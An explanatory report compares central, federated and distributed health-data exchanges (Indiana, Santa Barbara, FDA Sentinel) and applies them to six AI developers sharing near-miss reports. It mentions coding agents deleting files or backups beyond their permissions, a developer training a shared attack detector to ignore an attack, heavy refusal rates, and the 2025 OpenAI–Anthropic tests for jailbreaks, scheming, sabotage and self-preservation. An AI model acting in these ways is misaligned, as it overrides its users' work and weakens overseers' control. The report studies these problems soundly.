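Once the records are in one place, researchers can study questions nobody had in mind when the data were collected. McDonald and colleagues cite a study that linked erythromycin, a common antibiotic, to pyloric stenosis, a blockage of the stomach outlet, in newborns. A single doctor might see only a few babies with the condition in a career and have no reason to connect it with a drug.

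Analysts can also use central data to find gaps in other databases. Williams and colleagues report that by June 2020, analysts had identified 746,311 additional patients by matching the Indiana repository against the state's cancer registry.

A central store also lets one team check everybody's data as they arrive. Zafar and Dixon describe a laboratory that began to send results in "up/mL", a unit that doesn't exist. The network's software didn't recognise it and set aside 26,000 records for a person to review. The laboratory had mistyped "ug/mL", and a phone call and a few emails fixed the problem. Without a central check, every hospital that fetched one of those results would have had to spot the error itself.

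Another advantage of a central copy is that it can be used when the source is unavailable. McDonald and colleagues argued that an exchange without its own store depends on how long each hospital keeps its data and how quickly its computers respond. Such an exchange also can't retrieve records from a hospital whose systems are down. IHIE's *Indiana Network for Patient Care* lists among its success stories a 2024 cyberattack that halted a large health system. In such a case, though, the central copy ends with the last message the hospital sent, so it helps more with a patient's history than with recent events.

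In *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences*, Rujano, Boiten and colleagues (2024) compared five European research projects and concluded that central designs make it easier to link data and put them in a common form, while federated designs are easier to expand and to keep within the law.

### What it costs

The machines are cheap compared with the labour. In 2005, a $20,000 computer handled all of Indiana's messages using less than a tenth of its capacity. In 2007, Zafar and Dixon reported that the network needed two or three full-time staff to monitor more than 150 message streams and resolve problems. Mapping new codes took one to three full-time posts. That is a small staff for a network of this size, but the work is ongoing because laboratories keep adding tests.

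A larger problem is that a central repository contains only what participants send. In *Benchmarking INPC Using Birth Certificates*, Dreyer, Simon and Wing (2026) found that Indiana's repository held 55,519 linked pairs of mothers and infants, equal to about 70 percent of the 79,950 births the state registered in 2022. Coverage was low in some counties on the state border, perhaps because women there gave birth in hospitals in neighboring states. The 70 percent figure may be too high, since the researchers couldn't confirm that every pair came from a recorded delivery, and some families may have joined the system after the birth.

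The answer also depends on what counts as coverage. *Identification of Hypertension in Electronic Health Records Through Computable Phenotype Development* reports that the network captures information on 99 percent of people in Marion County, which contains Indianapolis. Dreyer and colleagues put coverage of the county's births at 50 to 75 percent. Both can be true, because a person may have an old blood test in the repository and still give birth at a hospital that sends it no data.

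The birth study also shows that translating data into common codes has limits. Among mothers in their thirties, the repository listed 1,247 as multiracial, while birth certificates for the entire state listed only 498. The two systems evidently record race differently, and a shared code can't correct for differences in how people filled in the form.

A central repository also does not put a whole country's data in one place. According to *Public Health Data Exchange Through Health Information Exchange Organizations*, 66 American exchanges have 539 million people in their indexes. That is far more than the US population, so many patients must appear in several exchanges, each of which holds part of their history.

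A central repository may also be copied. Titus Schleyer of Regenstrief told Healthcare Innovation in *How Indiana HIE Evolved From Data Repository to Pop Health Engine* (2025) that the institute keeps a "carbon copy" of the live repository for its own analysis. This lets researchers work without slowing the system that doctors use, but it also gives a thief a second complete copy to target.

### The six developers' 600 reports

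If developers A to F built a repository like Indiana's, the first difficulty would be getting reports into it. Laboratory results reach an exchange as a by-product of care, whereas a near-miss report exists only if somebody decides to write it. Developers could automate part of the reporting by logging every blocked command, but the volume would be a problem, and the log would miss odd cases that only a person would notice.

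It would also be hard to tell how much was missing from the pool. Dreyer and colleagues could use birth certificates because the state registers every birth, but there is no complete register of near misses. The best available check may be to count how many of the incidents that come to light in other ways, such as through journalists or outside researchers, were already in the pool.

Translating reports into a common format would require shared definitions, which don't exist yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that they asked for different information and sorted harms into incompatible categories. An attack on one model will often work on another, so a careful researcher might want to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in all their forms could take a day or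 more.

The reporting system FLARE-AI has six required questions and shows up to 30 optional ones when relevant. It turns the answers into a single machine-readable report for every affected developer, as well as for security agencies and public collections such as the AI Incident Database. At its release in July 2026, it was a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

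Contributors can fill in the same form in different ways, as Indiana found with its laboratories. To fix this, Indiana had central staff assign the codes, and this would suit the six developers too. At half an hour per report, one person could code all 600 in about eight weeks. B's "tool misuse" and C's "permissions error" would then get the same code, provided the reports had enough detail for the coder to see that they described the same fault.

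#### The same event or the same flaw

A patient record belongs to one patient, but two AI reports can be related either because they describe the same event or because they describe separate events caused by the same flaw. If both OpenAI and Hugging Face had reported the July breach, the pool would have held two accounts of one event, and counting both would overstate how often such incidents happen. If agents at two companies each delete files because of the same gap in their permissions, merging the reports would discard the evidence that the flaw is common.

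The AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news stories, files all reports of the same event under one incident. A pool would need a second kind of link, between reports of the same flaw. Indiana's exchange keeps a separate registration from every institution and links the ones that match. A pool that did the same could later remove a mistaken link without losing either report.

The Fellegi–Sunter method would work for these links, though with weaker fields. Suppose the 600 reports come from 100 faults, with six reports of each. There are 179,700 possible pairs, and 1,500 of them are true, so the odds against a random pair are about 119 to one. That takes only 6.9 points to overcome, compared with 22.7 for the Indiana registrations. The values of m and u below are invented, but they show the problem:

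| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault label chosen by the developer | 0.6 | 0.2 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| Exact text of the attacker's prompt | 0.3 | 0.001 | +8.2 | −0.5 |

When two reports have the same label, the odds are still about 40 to one against their describing the same fault. An identical prompt makes a match more likely than not, but a different prompt is only weak evidence against one, since attackers reword their prompts. Many near misses involve no attacker and so have no prompt to compare. A person or a language model would have to read those reports and judge whether they describe the same fault, and someone would then need to measure how often the judgments were wrong, as Grannis and colleagues did with their hand-checked pairs.

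Matching errors would do less harm in the pool than in a hospital. A false link might waste an engineer's afternoon, while a missed one could hide a pattern. Even with mediocre matching, A would learn that other developers had seen the same fault, though its count would probably be too low. If each of the other five developers had one report of A's fault, and the software found each link with the 63.7 percent success rate of the weaker Indiana algorithm, the chance of finding none would be below 1 percent. This assumes that the misses are independent, but if the other five all describe the fault in terms that A never uses, the software could miss every report.

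#### When a match gives the contributor away

Doctors in Indiana want to know which hospital ran a test, so the network shows them. AI developers would want the source of a report hidden from other members but visible to the pool's staff, who may need to ask questions. Hiding the source is difficult with only six members, because each member knows that any report it didn't write came from one of the other five. One distinctive detail, such as the name of an internal tool or a feature that only one company sells, may reveal which one.

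Some details are much safer to match on than others. An attack prompt circulating online reveals a lot about the flaw but little about who reported it. The name of an internal tool can reveal a lot about the company, perhaps without helping to explain the flaw. The pool's staff could match reports mainly on details like the prompt and remove the rest before anyone else saw a result.

Even then, a match alone can reveal who else reported a fault. If A reports a fault in a component that only A and D use, and learns from the pool that one other developer has seen it, A knows that it was D. The obvious protection is to announce a match only when at least three developers have reported the fault.

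This rule would do little harm when faults are common. If a fault makes up 1 percent of near misses everywhere, and A has already seen it, there is a 94 percent chance that at least two of the other five developers have seen it too. For a fault that makes up 0.2 percent, the chance falls to 23 percent. In another 41 percent of cases, exactly one other developer would have seen it, and the rule would keep A and that developer from learning that they had both seen it. An early warning would be most useful in those cases, because the fault isn't yet common enough for anyone to notice it alone.

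## How a federated query works

In a federated query design, participants keep their own records and send them only when someone asks for them. Health care organisations in Santa Barbara County, California, tried to build an exchange of this kind between 1998 and 2006. If the patient with the blood test had lived there instead of in Indianapolis, the design would have kept her result on the laboratory's own computers, and her doctors would have fetched it when they needed it. *Moving Toward Electronic Health Information Exchange* (Brailer, Augustinos and colleagues, 2003) describes the design in enough detail to follow a request through it. Its lead author, David Brailer, ran CareScience, which developed the software.

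### From the request to the record

The exchange first checked who was asking. Doctors were supposed to log in with a digital certificate, a file that proves the user's identity. The exchange's advisory committees insisted on certificates, but many doctors then asked for them to be optional because they were awkward to use in several offices. A certificate protects the organisation that answers the query, so the people who have to use it gain little from it.

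Next, the exchange used a central index to find out which organisations held the patient's records. The index listed every patient's identifying details, with links to the organisations that had their records, but the central site stored no clinical records. Software matched registrations that seemed to belong to the same person.

The exchange then sent the request to the organisations on the list, and each applied its own rules to decide whether to release the data. The doctor had to record that the patient had consented, and an organisation could still withhold data if the patient had told it to. Otherwise the policy was to "presume access", so nobody at the laboratory had to approve each request.

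Finally, somebody had to combine the records that came back. In Santa Barbara the doctor did most of this herself, opening each record in her browser from a list of links. Some sources supplied coded results, and others supplied scanned laboratory reports or even voice clips. Organisations could join more easily because they didn't have to convert their data first, but software couldn't compare a scanned result with a coded one. A network that merges the replies into a single record has to resolve such differences while the doctor waits, and it can't finish until the slowest source has answered.

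The designers called this "brokered" peer-to-peer exchange. It was technically a hybrid, but the owners kept their records, so it is still a good test of whether owners will take part if they keep control.

The permission check would be the hardest step for the six AI developers. A hospital can automate it because treating a patient is a routine reason to ask for her records. A's request for B's near-miss reports would probably go to B's lawyers, who would check the reports for users' private messages and trade secrets. B could speed this up by preparing shareable versions in advance, but that is most of the work of contributing to a central pool. B's main advantage over joining a pool would then be that it could still refuse a particular request or stop answering altogether.

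### Looking up the holder or asking everyone

A network without a record locator can broadcast the query, asking every participant whether it has records for the patient. If a network has 1,000 hospitals, and four besides the one asking hold the patient's records, the broadcast also goes to 995 hospitals that have none.

| | Record locator | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | One lookup and four requests | 999 requests |
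| Who learns that the hospital is asking about her | The index operator and the four hospitals | 999 hospitals, 995 of which hold no records on her |
| Who can see where she has been treated | The index operator, at any time | The hospital asking, from the replies |
| Effect of a missed match | Nobody asks the hospital that the index left out | One hospital fails to find her in its own files |

The index is sensitive even though it contains no medical details. An entry showing that a psychiatric hospital has a record on someone reveals something private about that person.

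A directory is a middle option. *Health information exchange policies of 11 diverse health systems* describes Care Everywhere, a network for hospitals that use Epic's record software. Epic keeps a directory of participating institutions, which contact one another directly to match patients and share records. A hospital can use such a directory to query only the places where a patient remembers being treated, but it will miss any she has forgotten.

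With six developers, a broadcast takes five messages, so an index would save little traffic. The choice depends more on what each method discloses. An index with the date, fault type and holder of every report would show its operator how many near misses each company had recorded and when. A cluster of entries from D in one week might suggest trouble with a new model. Broadcasting avoids this, but all five competitors learn what A is looking for.

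But broadcasting would probably find more matches. An index lookup depends on the labels developers chose when filing their reports, so A would still miss B's and C's cases. If A broadcast a description of the fault, engineers at B and C could search the full text of their own reports for the behaviour.

### Carequality and TEFCA

American hospitals now send many of their queries through networks of networks. Carequality, a non-profit membership organisation, supports data sharing among regional exchanges and record systems, according to *The Patient Role in a Federal National-Scale Health Information Exchange*. Its members agree on common rules and query one another directly, without a central store of records. The messages follow technical standards that Spanakis, Sfakianakis and colleagues (2021) describe in *Emerging and Established Trends to Support Secure Health Information Exchange*.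 One standard lets a system look up a patient by name and other details, and another lets it query and retrieve records from another community of providers.

TEFCA, the national framework, has a similar structure with more layers. ASTP/ONC's *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update* (2026) explains that the federal health technology office sets overall policy, a coordinating body oversees the system, and approved networks connect directly to each other. Each network connects its own participants. A hospital's query therefore goes to the hospital's network, then to other networks, and from there to the organisations that may hold records. The framework includes a shared directory and record location, so a query doesn't have to reach every clinic in the country. TEFCA has no central database of patient records, but the coordinating body is still a hub that everyone depends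 on.

TEFCA's total traffic reached a billion records in June. By mid-August 2026 it had passed 1.5 billion, according to *ONC Increases Funding for TEFCA RCE in New Contract Year* (2026) by The Sequoia Project, the non-profit that coordinates TEFCA. The Sequoia Project put the number of participating organisations above 100,000.

These counts don't show how often a query gets an answer. Calculating a response rate would require the number of queries that reached an organisation with relevant records, and the number of those it answered. One successful query can return many documents, so the total could keep rising even if a tenth of hospitals with relevant records never replied. A federated system for AI developers should record unanswered queries from the start, because a missing reply matters more when the pool has few members and faults are rare.

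### What happened in Santa Barbara

Santa Barbara looked like an easy place to start. Robert Miller, a health economist who studied the project, said the county had only three major hospitals and one laboratory, according to Medical Device Daily. The local public health insurer wanted to try shared records, and the California HealthCare Foundation (CHCF) provided the $10 million. The designers knew that disputes over ownership and control had hurt the community networks of the 1990s, so they left each organisation's data in place. By 2003 the exchange had 12 participants, including hospital groups, clinics, a laboratory company and the local medical society. Each organisation on its governing council had one vote.

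CareScience found no product that met the requirements, so it built new software. Some of the vendors it considered worried that easy exchange would reduce their consulting work and make customers harder to keep. The software was due in early 2002, but matching patients, designing the screens and dealing with slow replies were harder than expected. In July 2003, Brailer and colleagues reported a pilot in 17 offices and planned to open the exchange to the whole county later that year. The exchange went live in 2006, according to *Pioneering regional health network logs off for the final time* (Dolan, 2007).

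Leaving the data with their owners caused some of the delay. Phil Greene, who chaired the exchange for most of its life, said it needed expensive connections to each owner's old computer systems. Indiana's repository also had to connect to every source, but its sources only had to send messages, not answer outside requests at any hour.

The lawyers caused more delay, according to *What Killed the Santa Barbara County Care Data Exchange?*, a California Healthline column by Bruce Fried, a partner at the exchange's law firm who later joined CareScience's board. A lawyer for one major hospital asked whether the design complied with state privacy law. The exchange hired Fried's firm, hoping that a national firm's opinion would satisfy everybody, but each hospital wanted advice from its own lawyers. Near the end, Fried writes, one important provider was making demands that would have required changing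 the system's architecture.

The participants also never settled their disagreement about who would be liable if a patient was harmed because wrong data got into the system or somebody misused correct data. Robert Reid, a former chair of the exchange who also worked for its largest data provider, said it should have dealt with liability before going live. Once it was running, the exchange spent its remaining money while the lawyers kept reviewing the question and the providers put off paying.

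By then the exchange had few other sources of money. CHCF had begun reducing its funding in 2001 and had expected the community to take over by the end of 2003. California Healthline's *Privacy, Cost Concerns Shutter Data Exchange Program* reports that a matching grant of about $500,000 was available, but the rest had to come from the organisations that supplied the data. They saw no value in keeping the exchange going. It closed on 31 December 2006, when only two organisations were supplying data.

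The 2003 report had forecast a better result. Its financial model, prepared with the consultancy McKinsey, predicted that a region like Santa Barbara would gain more than $1 million a year after costs, even without counting improvements in care. But a hospital might still have hesitated. In the report's example of a large region, a hospital spends $120,000 a year and gets $290,000 back, but $180,000 of that comes from putting its own results online for doctors, which it could do without a regional exchange. At least nine separate systems for reporting results were already competing for doctors in Santa Barbara.

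### Two explanations for the failure

In *The Santa Barbara County Care Data Exchange*, Miller and Miller (2007) conclude that participants found "no compelling value proposition" in the exchange's first services. They think other exchanges could fail for the same reason, even with better software and stronger local leadership, unless some mix of grants, incentives and legal mandates supports services that are useful to society but unprofitable.

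Brailer also blamed the business model, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about subsidies. Health Imaging's *Failed Santa Barbara RHIO offers lessons learned* quotes him saying the providers "had nothing at risk". The foundation's money allowed them to join without investing or preparing, and they lost nothing if it was badly spent. He later opposed federal subsidies as the government's first national coordinator for health information technology. Healthcare Innovation's *Post-Mortem of a RHIO* (2011) lists his other lessons, including avoiding tight top-down control and addressing providers' fear that exchange will hurt their finances.

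Brailer's later account is hard to reconcile with what he wrote at the time. In 2007 he said it had been clear to him in 2002 that the project had run its course, but in 2003 he co-wrote a report describing it as on the verge of widespread use. He also blamed top-down control, although the report described a loose arrangement that left most decisions to the participants. Perhaps both descriptions are partly right, since the participants set policy while a programme office run by his company handled the money and oversaw the work. Brailer had an interest in how people explained the failure because his company's software was late, though he admitted that the contractor had been too optimistic and had oversold the project. Miller and Miller were more independent of the project, but their evaluation was published by CHCF, which had funded the exchange.

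Miller and Miller's explanation probably accounts for more of the failure. When the grant ran down, the providers could have paid to keep the service but decided it wasn't worth it. Ending the subsidy sooner would not have made other hospitals' records more useful in a county with so few hospitals. Brailer's point about subsidies better explains why it took eight years to find out that the providers wouldn't pay.

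Leaving the data with their owners was not enough to win participation. According to California Healthline, the exchange had largely solved the technical problem of keeping local control, but its members still held back because of liability, cost and doubts about the value of the service. Local control may still have helped, as some of the 12 participants might never have joined a central database. But if six AI developers agreed to keep their own reports, they would settle only who has custody. Each would still need a reason to answer the others' questions and an agreement about what happens if an answer causes harm.

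### A simulation of central and distributed storage

Some critics think leaving records at their source is a mistake even when everyone wants to share. In *Where should electronic records for patients be stored?*, Lapsia, Lamb and Yasnoff (2012) used a simulation to compare distributed storage with storing each patient's records in one place. They varied how many places held a patient's records and how likely the patient was to need care. For each design, they measured the number of transactions and how often the system failed to retrieve data.

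The distributed design needed significantly more transactions than the central one when a patient's records were in more than four places, and had significantly more failed retrievals when they were in two or more. This is expected, because a central design needs only one retrieval before a doctor's visit and one deposit after it, however many places the patient has been. In a distributed design, the doctor's system has to query every place that holds a record, and each query adds a chance of failure.

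Statistical significance doesn't show how large the difference is, and in a simulation, running more trials can make even a tiny difference significant. The size of the difference depends mainly on how often each source is assumed to fail. Lapsia and colleagues found that failures increased in proportion to the number of places. But *Putting Health IT on the Path to Success* (Yasnoff, Sweeney and Shortliffe, 2013) cites their simulation as showing that distributed storage is "exponentially more likely" to provide incomplete records.

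Arithmetic supports the milder version. If each source independently fails to answer 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of *k* sources fails is 1 − 0.99^*k*. That is 2.0 percent for two sources, 4.9 percent for five and 9.6 percent for ten. The risk grows slightly more slowly than the number of sources.

Yasnoff, Sweeney and Shortliffe also favoured an alternative, "health record banks", which are central stores in which patients decide who can see their records. All three were unpaid board members of an alliance that promotes these banks, and Yasnoff chaired it. Their interest is a reason to check which drawbacks the comparison leaves out, though it doesn't invalidate the simulation. In *Comprehensive Electronic Patient Information When and Where Needed* (2017), Yasnoff acknowledged that a central database could lose all its data in one incident. Health Data Management's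 *Why the Personal Grid may be the best way to share records* reports that patients and clinicians had rejected his original idea of a single database because they feared theft. His revised design still stores the records centrally but encrypts each patient's file separately.

Yasnoff and colleagues also object that a distributed system can be very slow to search a whole population. To find every patient who has chest pain and takes a certain drug, it may have to collect each person's scattered records before it can check them, because one hospital may have recorded the pain and another the drug. This objection seems especially relevant to AI developers.

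Near-miss reports mostly avoid this problem because one developer usually holds the whole account. All six developers could search their own files at the same time and return any matches. The exceptions are events that involve two organisations, such as the Hugging Face breach.

### When one developer doesn't answer

If an analyst queries all six developers, and each answers 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the analyst hears from 95 percent of them on average. But all six answer only 73.5 percent (0.95⁶) of queries, so more than a quarter of the results are incomplete. When A sends the query, only the other five have to answer, and all five do so 77.4 percent of the time. To get answers from all six 95 percent of the time, each would need to answer about 99.1 percent of the time.

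Failures may not be independent. If several developers use the same cloud provider, one outage could stop them all from responding. More than 73.5 percent of answers would then be complete, but the incomplete ones would be missing more data.

The analyst can easily deal with temporary outages by asking again the next day. If the second attempt is independent of the first, each developer has a 99.75 percent chance of answering at least once, and the chance of hearing from all six rises to 98.5 percent. Asking again helps much less if a developer's lawyers have blocked the answer.

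A missing answer does more damage when the fault is rare. Suppose the average response rate is 95 percent, and A has seen a fault once and will treat it as a pattern if at least two other developers have seen it too. If all five others have seen it, A needs replies from only two of them, and the chance of getting at least two is over 99.99 percent. If only two have seen it, both must reply, and the chance of that is 0.95², or about 90 percent. A would then miss the pattern about one time in ten.

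The problem is worse if developers are less likely to answer when they have something to hide. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that D has seen A's fault. D stays silent 5 percent of the time when it has no matching report, and half the time when it does. When D is silent, the chance that it has seen the fault is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 71 percent.

D would still answer 86 percent of queries, which might not look suspicious. But if A can work out what D's silence probably means, D can anticipate this and has a reason to reply "no match" instead. Replies should at least distinguish between "we searched and found nothing" and "we didn't search". Then A would know which results were incomplete, and D would have to make a false statement to hide a case.

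### What the question gives away

A query also reveals information about its sender. When a hospital asks for a patient's records, the other hospitals learn that the patient is probably being treated there. A developer's query can reveal much more, because A has to describe the fault precisely to get useful matches. If A asks whether anyone has seen a coding agent delete backups after losing permission to edit files, its competitors will guess that A's agent did that. They may also learn about an unannounced product, and could infer from a burst of queries that a launch is close. Like an incident report, the query is evidence that A knew about the problem.

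A federated system sends A's question to the companies that could benefit most from knowing A's weaknesses, while a central repository would send it only to the staff or software running the search. A relay could remove A's name, but with so few members, this would do little to hide who asked.

A could ask a vaguer question, such as whether anyone has seen an agent delete files. That would reveal less about A, but it would bring back more irrelevant reports, so the other developers would have to disclose more about themselves. All six developers could instead send the same list of questions every month, so that asking about a fault would reveal nothing about the company that asked. But the list would leave out faults that nobody had thought of, which are the ones A would most want to ask about.

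## Sending the question and returning only the answer

If A only wants to know how common its fault is, the other developers can each search their own files and reply with a number, without sending any reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses this kind of distributed analysis to check the safety of medicines, through a network called Sentinel. The Sentinel Initiative lists academic medical centres, health systems and insurers such as Aetna as participants. Some of them compete for the same customers, and they all keep their own data.

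### How Sentinel answers a question

The FDA's description of the system gives these steps:

1. Each participant converts its billing data and health records into one shared format, the Sentinel Common Data Model, on its own computers.
2. The FDA designs a study with Sentinel's operations centre. They decide, for example, which drugs to compare and which diagnoses count as harm.
3. The operations centre writes one program and sends it to the participants.
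4. Each participant runs the program on its own converted data.
5. Each sends back results that don't identify patients.

The shared format makes this practical. Without it, the centre would need a different program for every participant, and small differences between the programs could look like differences between the drugs.

Participants also need to trust the program, because it runs inside their own systems. Rujano and colleagues say that federated projects may need a lot of openness and checking before partners are confident that such programs are secure. Sentinel helps by publishing its code, and the Sentinel Initiative's *Engage Sentinel* links to the standard query programs, which anyone can inspect.

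The Sentinel Initiative counts 405 million patients with at least one day of medical and drug coverage in its network, of whom 138.7 million are still adding new data. The total exceeds the US population, probably because it covers many years and people who change insurer can appear under more than one identifier. The data cover 1.5 billion person-years, an average of 3.7 years per patient counted, so Sentinel is better suited to detecting harms that appear soon after someone starts a drug than those that take decades.

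One of its early questions was about dabigatran, then a new blood thinner. The FDA had received many reports of serious bleeding in people who took it. But doctors tend to report problems with new drugs more often than with familiar ones, so the reports couldn't show whether dabigatran was worse than warfarin, the older alternative. In 2012 the FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare bleeding rates. New users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin.

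That quick comparison didn't adjust for differences between the patients who took each drug. A larger FDA study of Medicare patients in 2014 did, and it found more major stomach and intestinal bleeding with dabigatran, but fewer strokes and deaths.

AI developers would have the same problem with raw counts. If D reports 20 near misses and E reports five, D's agents may be less safe, or they may have run ten times as many tasks. A useful query would return the number of tasks as well as the number of faults.

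The Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* reports that more than 120 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to FDA regulatory action or discussion. Contributing to discussion is an easy standard to meet, but the figure shows that the network regularly produces answers, which the Santa Barbara exchange never did.

### What a count leaves out

A doctor needs her patient's whole record, but the FDA can compare two drugs without knowing who took them. If the result is surprising, though, the FDA can't tell why from the count. To read the unusual cases, it has to make a separate request to the organisations that hold them.

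A would have the same difficulty. It would learn from a reply of "six cases" that the fault was real and fairly common, but not what caused it or how anyone had fixed it. The count could still save a lot of work, because A would know whether it was worth asking the other developers' lawyers to release the reports.

Distributed analysis also works best on data that a simple program can read. Insurance claims suit it well, because each drug and diagnosis has a code. BWH Clinical & Research News' *Improving the surveillance of medical product safety* (2024) says that Sentinel previously couldn't make efficient use of large volumes of free text, such as doctors' notes. The FDA and its partners spent four years choosing and organising data for an extension that addresses this. *The FDA Sentinel Real World Evidence Data Enterprise (RWE-DE)* describes two new networks, which link health records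 to insurance claims. The commercial network covers 21 million people and the academic network covers 4.5 million, but the standard process for storing free-text notes applies only to the academic network.

Near-miss reports are mostly free text, so the six developers would start with the kind of data that is hardest for Sentinel. But they could use language models, which Sentinel lacked when it began. Instead of writing a program that counts codes, A could describe the fault, and each developer could have a model compare that description with every report. This would work only if the models made similar judgments. If B's model counted every deleted file and C's counted only deleted backups, the total would be meaningless. All six could run the same open model, or they could first test their own models on a shared set of invented reports and compare the answers.

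A central store can return only the answer too. In France's Health Data Hub, which Rujano and colleagues also examined, approved researchers analyse the data in a secure workspace without internet access and can take out only anonymised results. The six developers could do the same with a central repository, but they would have to trust whoever ran it.

### Adding up numbers without showing them

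Sentinel's operations centre receives results from each participant, so it can see whose they are. Rival AI developers might not want anyone else to know how many near misses they have had. They could use a secure sum, which gives everyone the total while hiding the individual numbers.

Suppose developers A, B and C have had 4, 7 and 2 near misses of a certain kind. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one developer adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 35, A and C on 12, and B and C on 58.

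| Developer | True count | Random numbers | Masked count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +35 +12 | 51 |
| B | 7 | −35 +58 | 30 |
| C | 2 | −12 −58 | −68 |
| Total | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The developers publish only the masked counts. Each random number is added once and subtracted once, so the random numbers cancel out and the masked counts still add up to 13.

With numbers this small, a masked count can hint at the true one. The usual solution is to draw the random numbers from a fixed range, such as 0 to 999, and let the arithmetic wrap around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12. C's −68 becomes 932, and the three masked counts total 1,013, which wraps around to 13. Every masked value from 0 to 999 is then equally likely, whatever the true count, so readers can learn nothing about C's true count from its published number alone.

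The method fails if somebody drops out halfway. If C never publishes its masked count, A's and B's add up to 81, which is useless. A and B can repair the total by revealing the random numbers they shared with C. Subtracting 12 and 58 from 81 leaves 11, the correct total for the two of them. But if C's masked count arrives late, anyone can add 12 and 58 to −68 and find that C had two near misses. A real system would need extra protection against this, or would have to start again with new random numbers.

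Even when the method works perfectly, the total itself can reveal too much:

- **Collusion:** A and B can add their own counts, subtract 11 from 13, and learn that C had two. With six developers, five would have to work together to expose the sixth exactly.
- **Changes in membership:** If D joins and the total rises from 13 to 18 while the other counts stay the same, everybody knows that D had five.
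- **Overlapping questions:** If only D sells a certain tool, a rival can ask for all near misses and then for all those that didn't involve that tool. The difference is D's count for the tool.
- **Low totals:** If the total were 4, A would know that B and C had none.

The developers could refuse to answer questions that are too similar, or wait for several members to join before publishing a new total. They could also add random noise to the result. This works well for large totals, but hiding a count between 0 and 10 would take noise of roughly 10. An error of that size hardly matters in a total of 5,000, but A would learn very little from a total of 13.

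A secure sum also can't stop a developer from lying, and the other developers can't question a number they don't see. If A enters 0 instead of 4, the published total is 9. A can add its 4 back to get the right total, but B and C are left with the wrong one.

### Training a shared model

Participants can also send back changes to a model instead of a number. In federated learning, several organisations train one AI model together without pooling their data. A server sends out the current model, each participant trains it further on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines them into a new version. The six developers could use this method to build a detector for attack prompts without showing one another the prompts they had collected.

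Updates to the model can reveal some of the data behind them. McWeeney (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, warns that someone who gets into the server may be able to infer participants' data from the model and its updates, even though the server stores none of that data. A compromised participant could also put other participants' data at risk or corrupt the shared model. For the most sensitive projects, the framework requires added noise, encryption that allows calculations on encrypted numbers, or both.

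A secure sum can also hide each participant's changes, since the server needs only their total. But this makes a corrupted contribution harder to spot. If one developer trained the detector to ignore a certain attack, the secure sum would help hide who had done it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

A total hides test results less well than near misses, because each developer in the invented case has only one test result. Suppose the six developers use a secure sum to count how many of their models can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, with each entering 1 for yes or 0 for no. If the total is 0 or 6, every developer learns all the others' results. If it is 1, the developer that entered the 1 learns that it is ahead of all its competitors, which it might value more than the safety information.

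OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct method in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published their findings at the same time in August. In distributed analysis, Anthropic would have run OpenAI's tests on its own models and sent back only the scores. Instead, the company that wrote the tests also ran them and saw every reply, so it didn't have to trust its rival's scores, but the rival had to share more information.

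The access was still fairly limited. OpenAI (2025) says it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters, because they would have interfered with the tests. Apart from that change, a paying customer could have learned much of the same information.

OpenAI compared the two Claude models with four of its own:

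| Area | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Following the system's instructions when a user's requests conflict with them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | The Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made up more |
| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best |

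Anthropic tested for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation in simulated situations. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 in most of the areas tested. Both companies published results in which a competitor's model did better than their own, which makes the findings more believable. But both chose which tests to run, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published, so its results were partly out of date.

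*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing can find blind spots specific to one company. The exercise provides some support for this, because OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried unusual situations, including some about whistleblowing, that went beyond the areas OpenAI prioritised in its own testing.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of the story, the proposed agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data.

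*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a second-hand account that the companies abandoned the deal after it reached the contract stage, for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. A tester could use the replies to train a cheaper copy of the rival's model, and a written warning from a competitor would carry the same legal risk as an incident report. Both are plausible, but neither explains why the companies managed the 2025 exercise but not the second one. The proposed ban on keeping data would have reduced the risk of copying, but it might also have made the results harder to check later if it meant deleting the transcripts.

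### Why two scores may not be comparable

OpenAI warned readers not to treat its results as exact comparisons, partly because each company knew its own models much better than its rival's. In its test of conflicting instructions, for example, OpenAI tested Claude with attacks that people had found by experimenting on particular OpenAI models. An attack adjusted until it fools one model will often work less well on another, so Claude's good result was partly to be expected. According to the summary of Anthropic's report, some of Anthropic's test set-ups may likewise have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage, and outside users couldn't reach all of the models' features.

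Settings and grading also affected the results. In one test, Claude resisted jailbreaks better with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In another, it appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the software that graded the replies.

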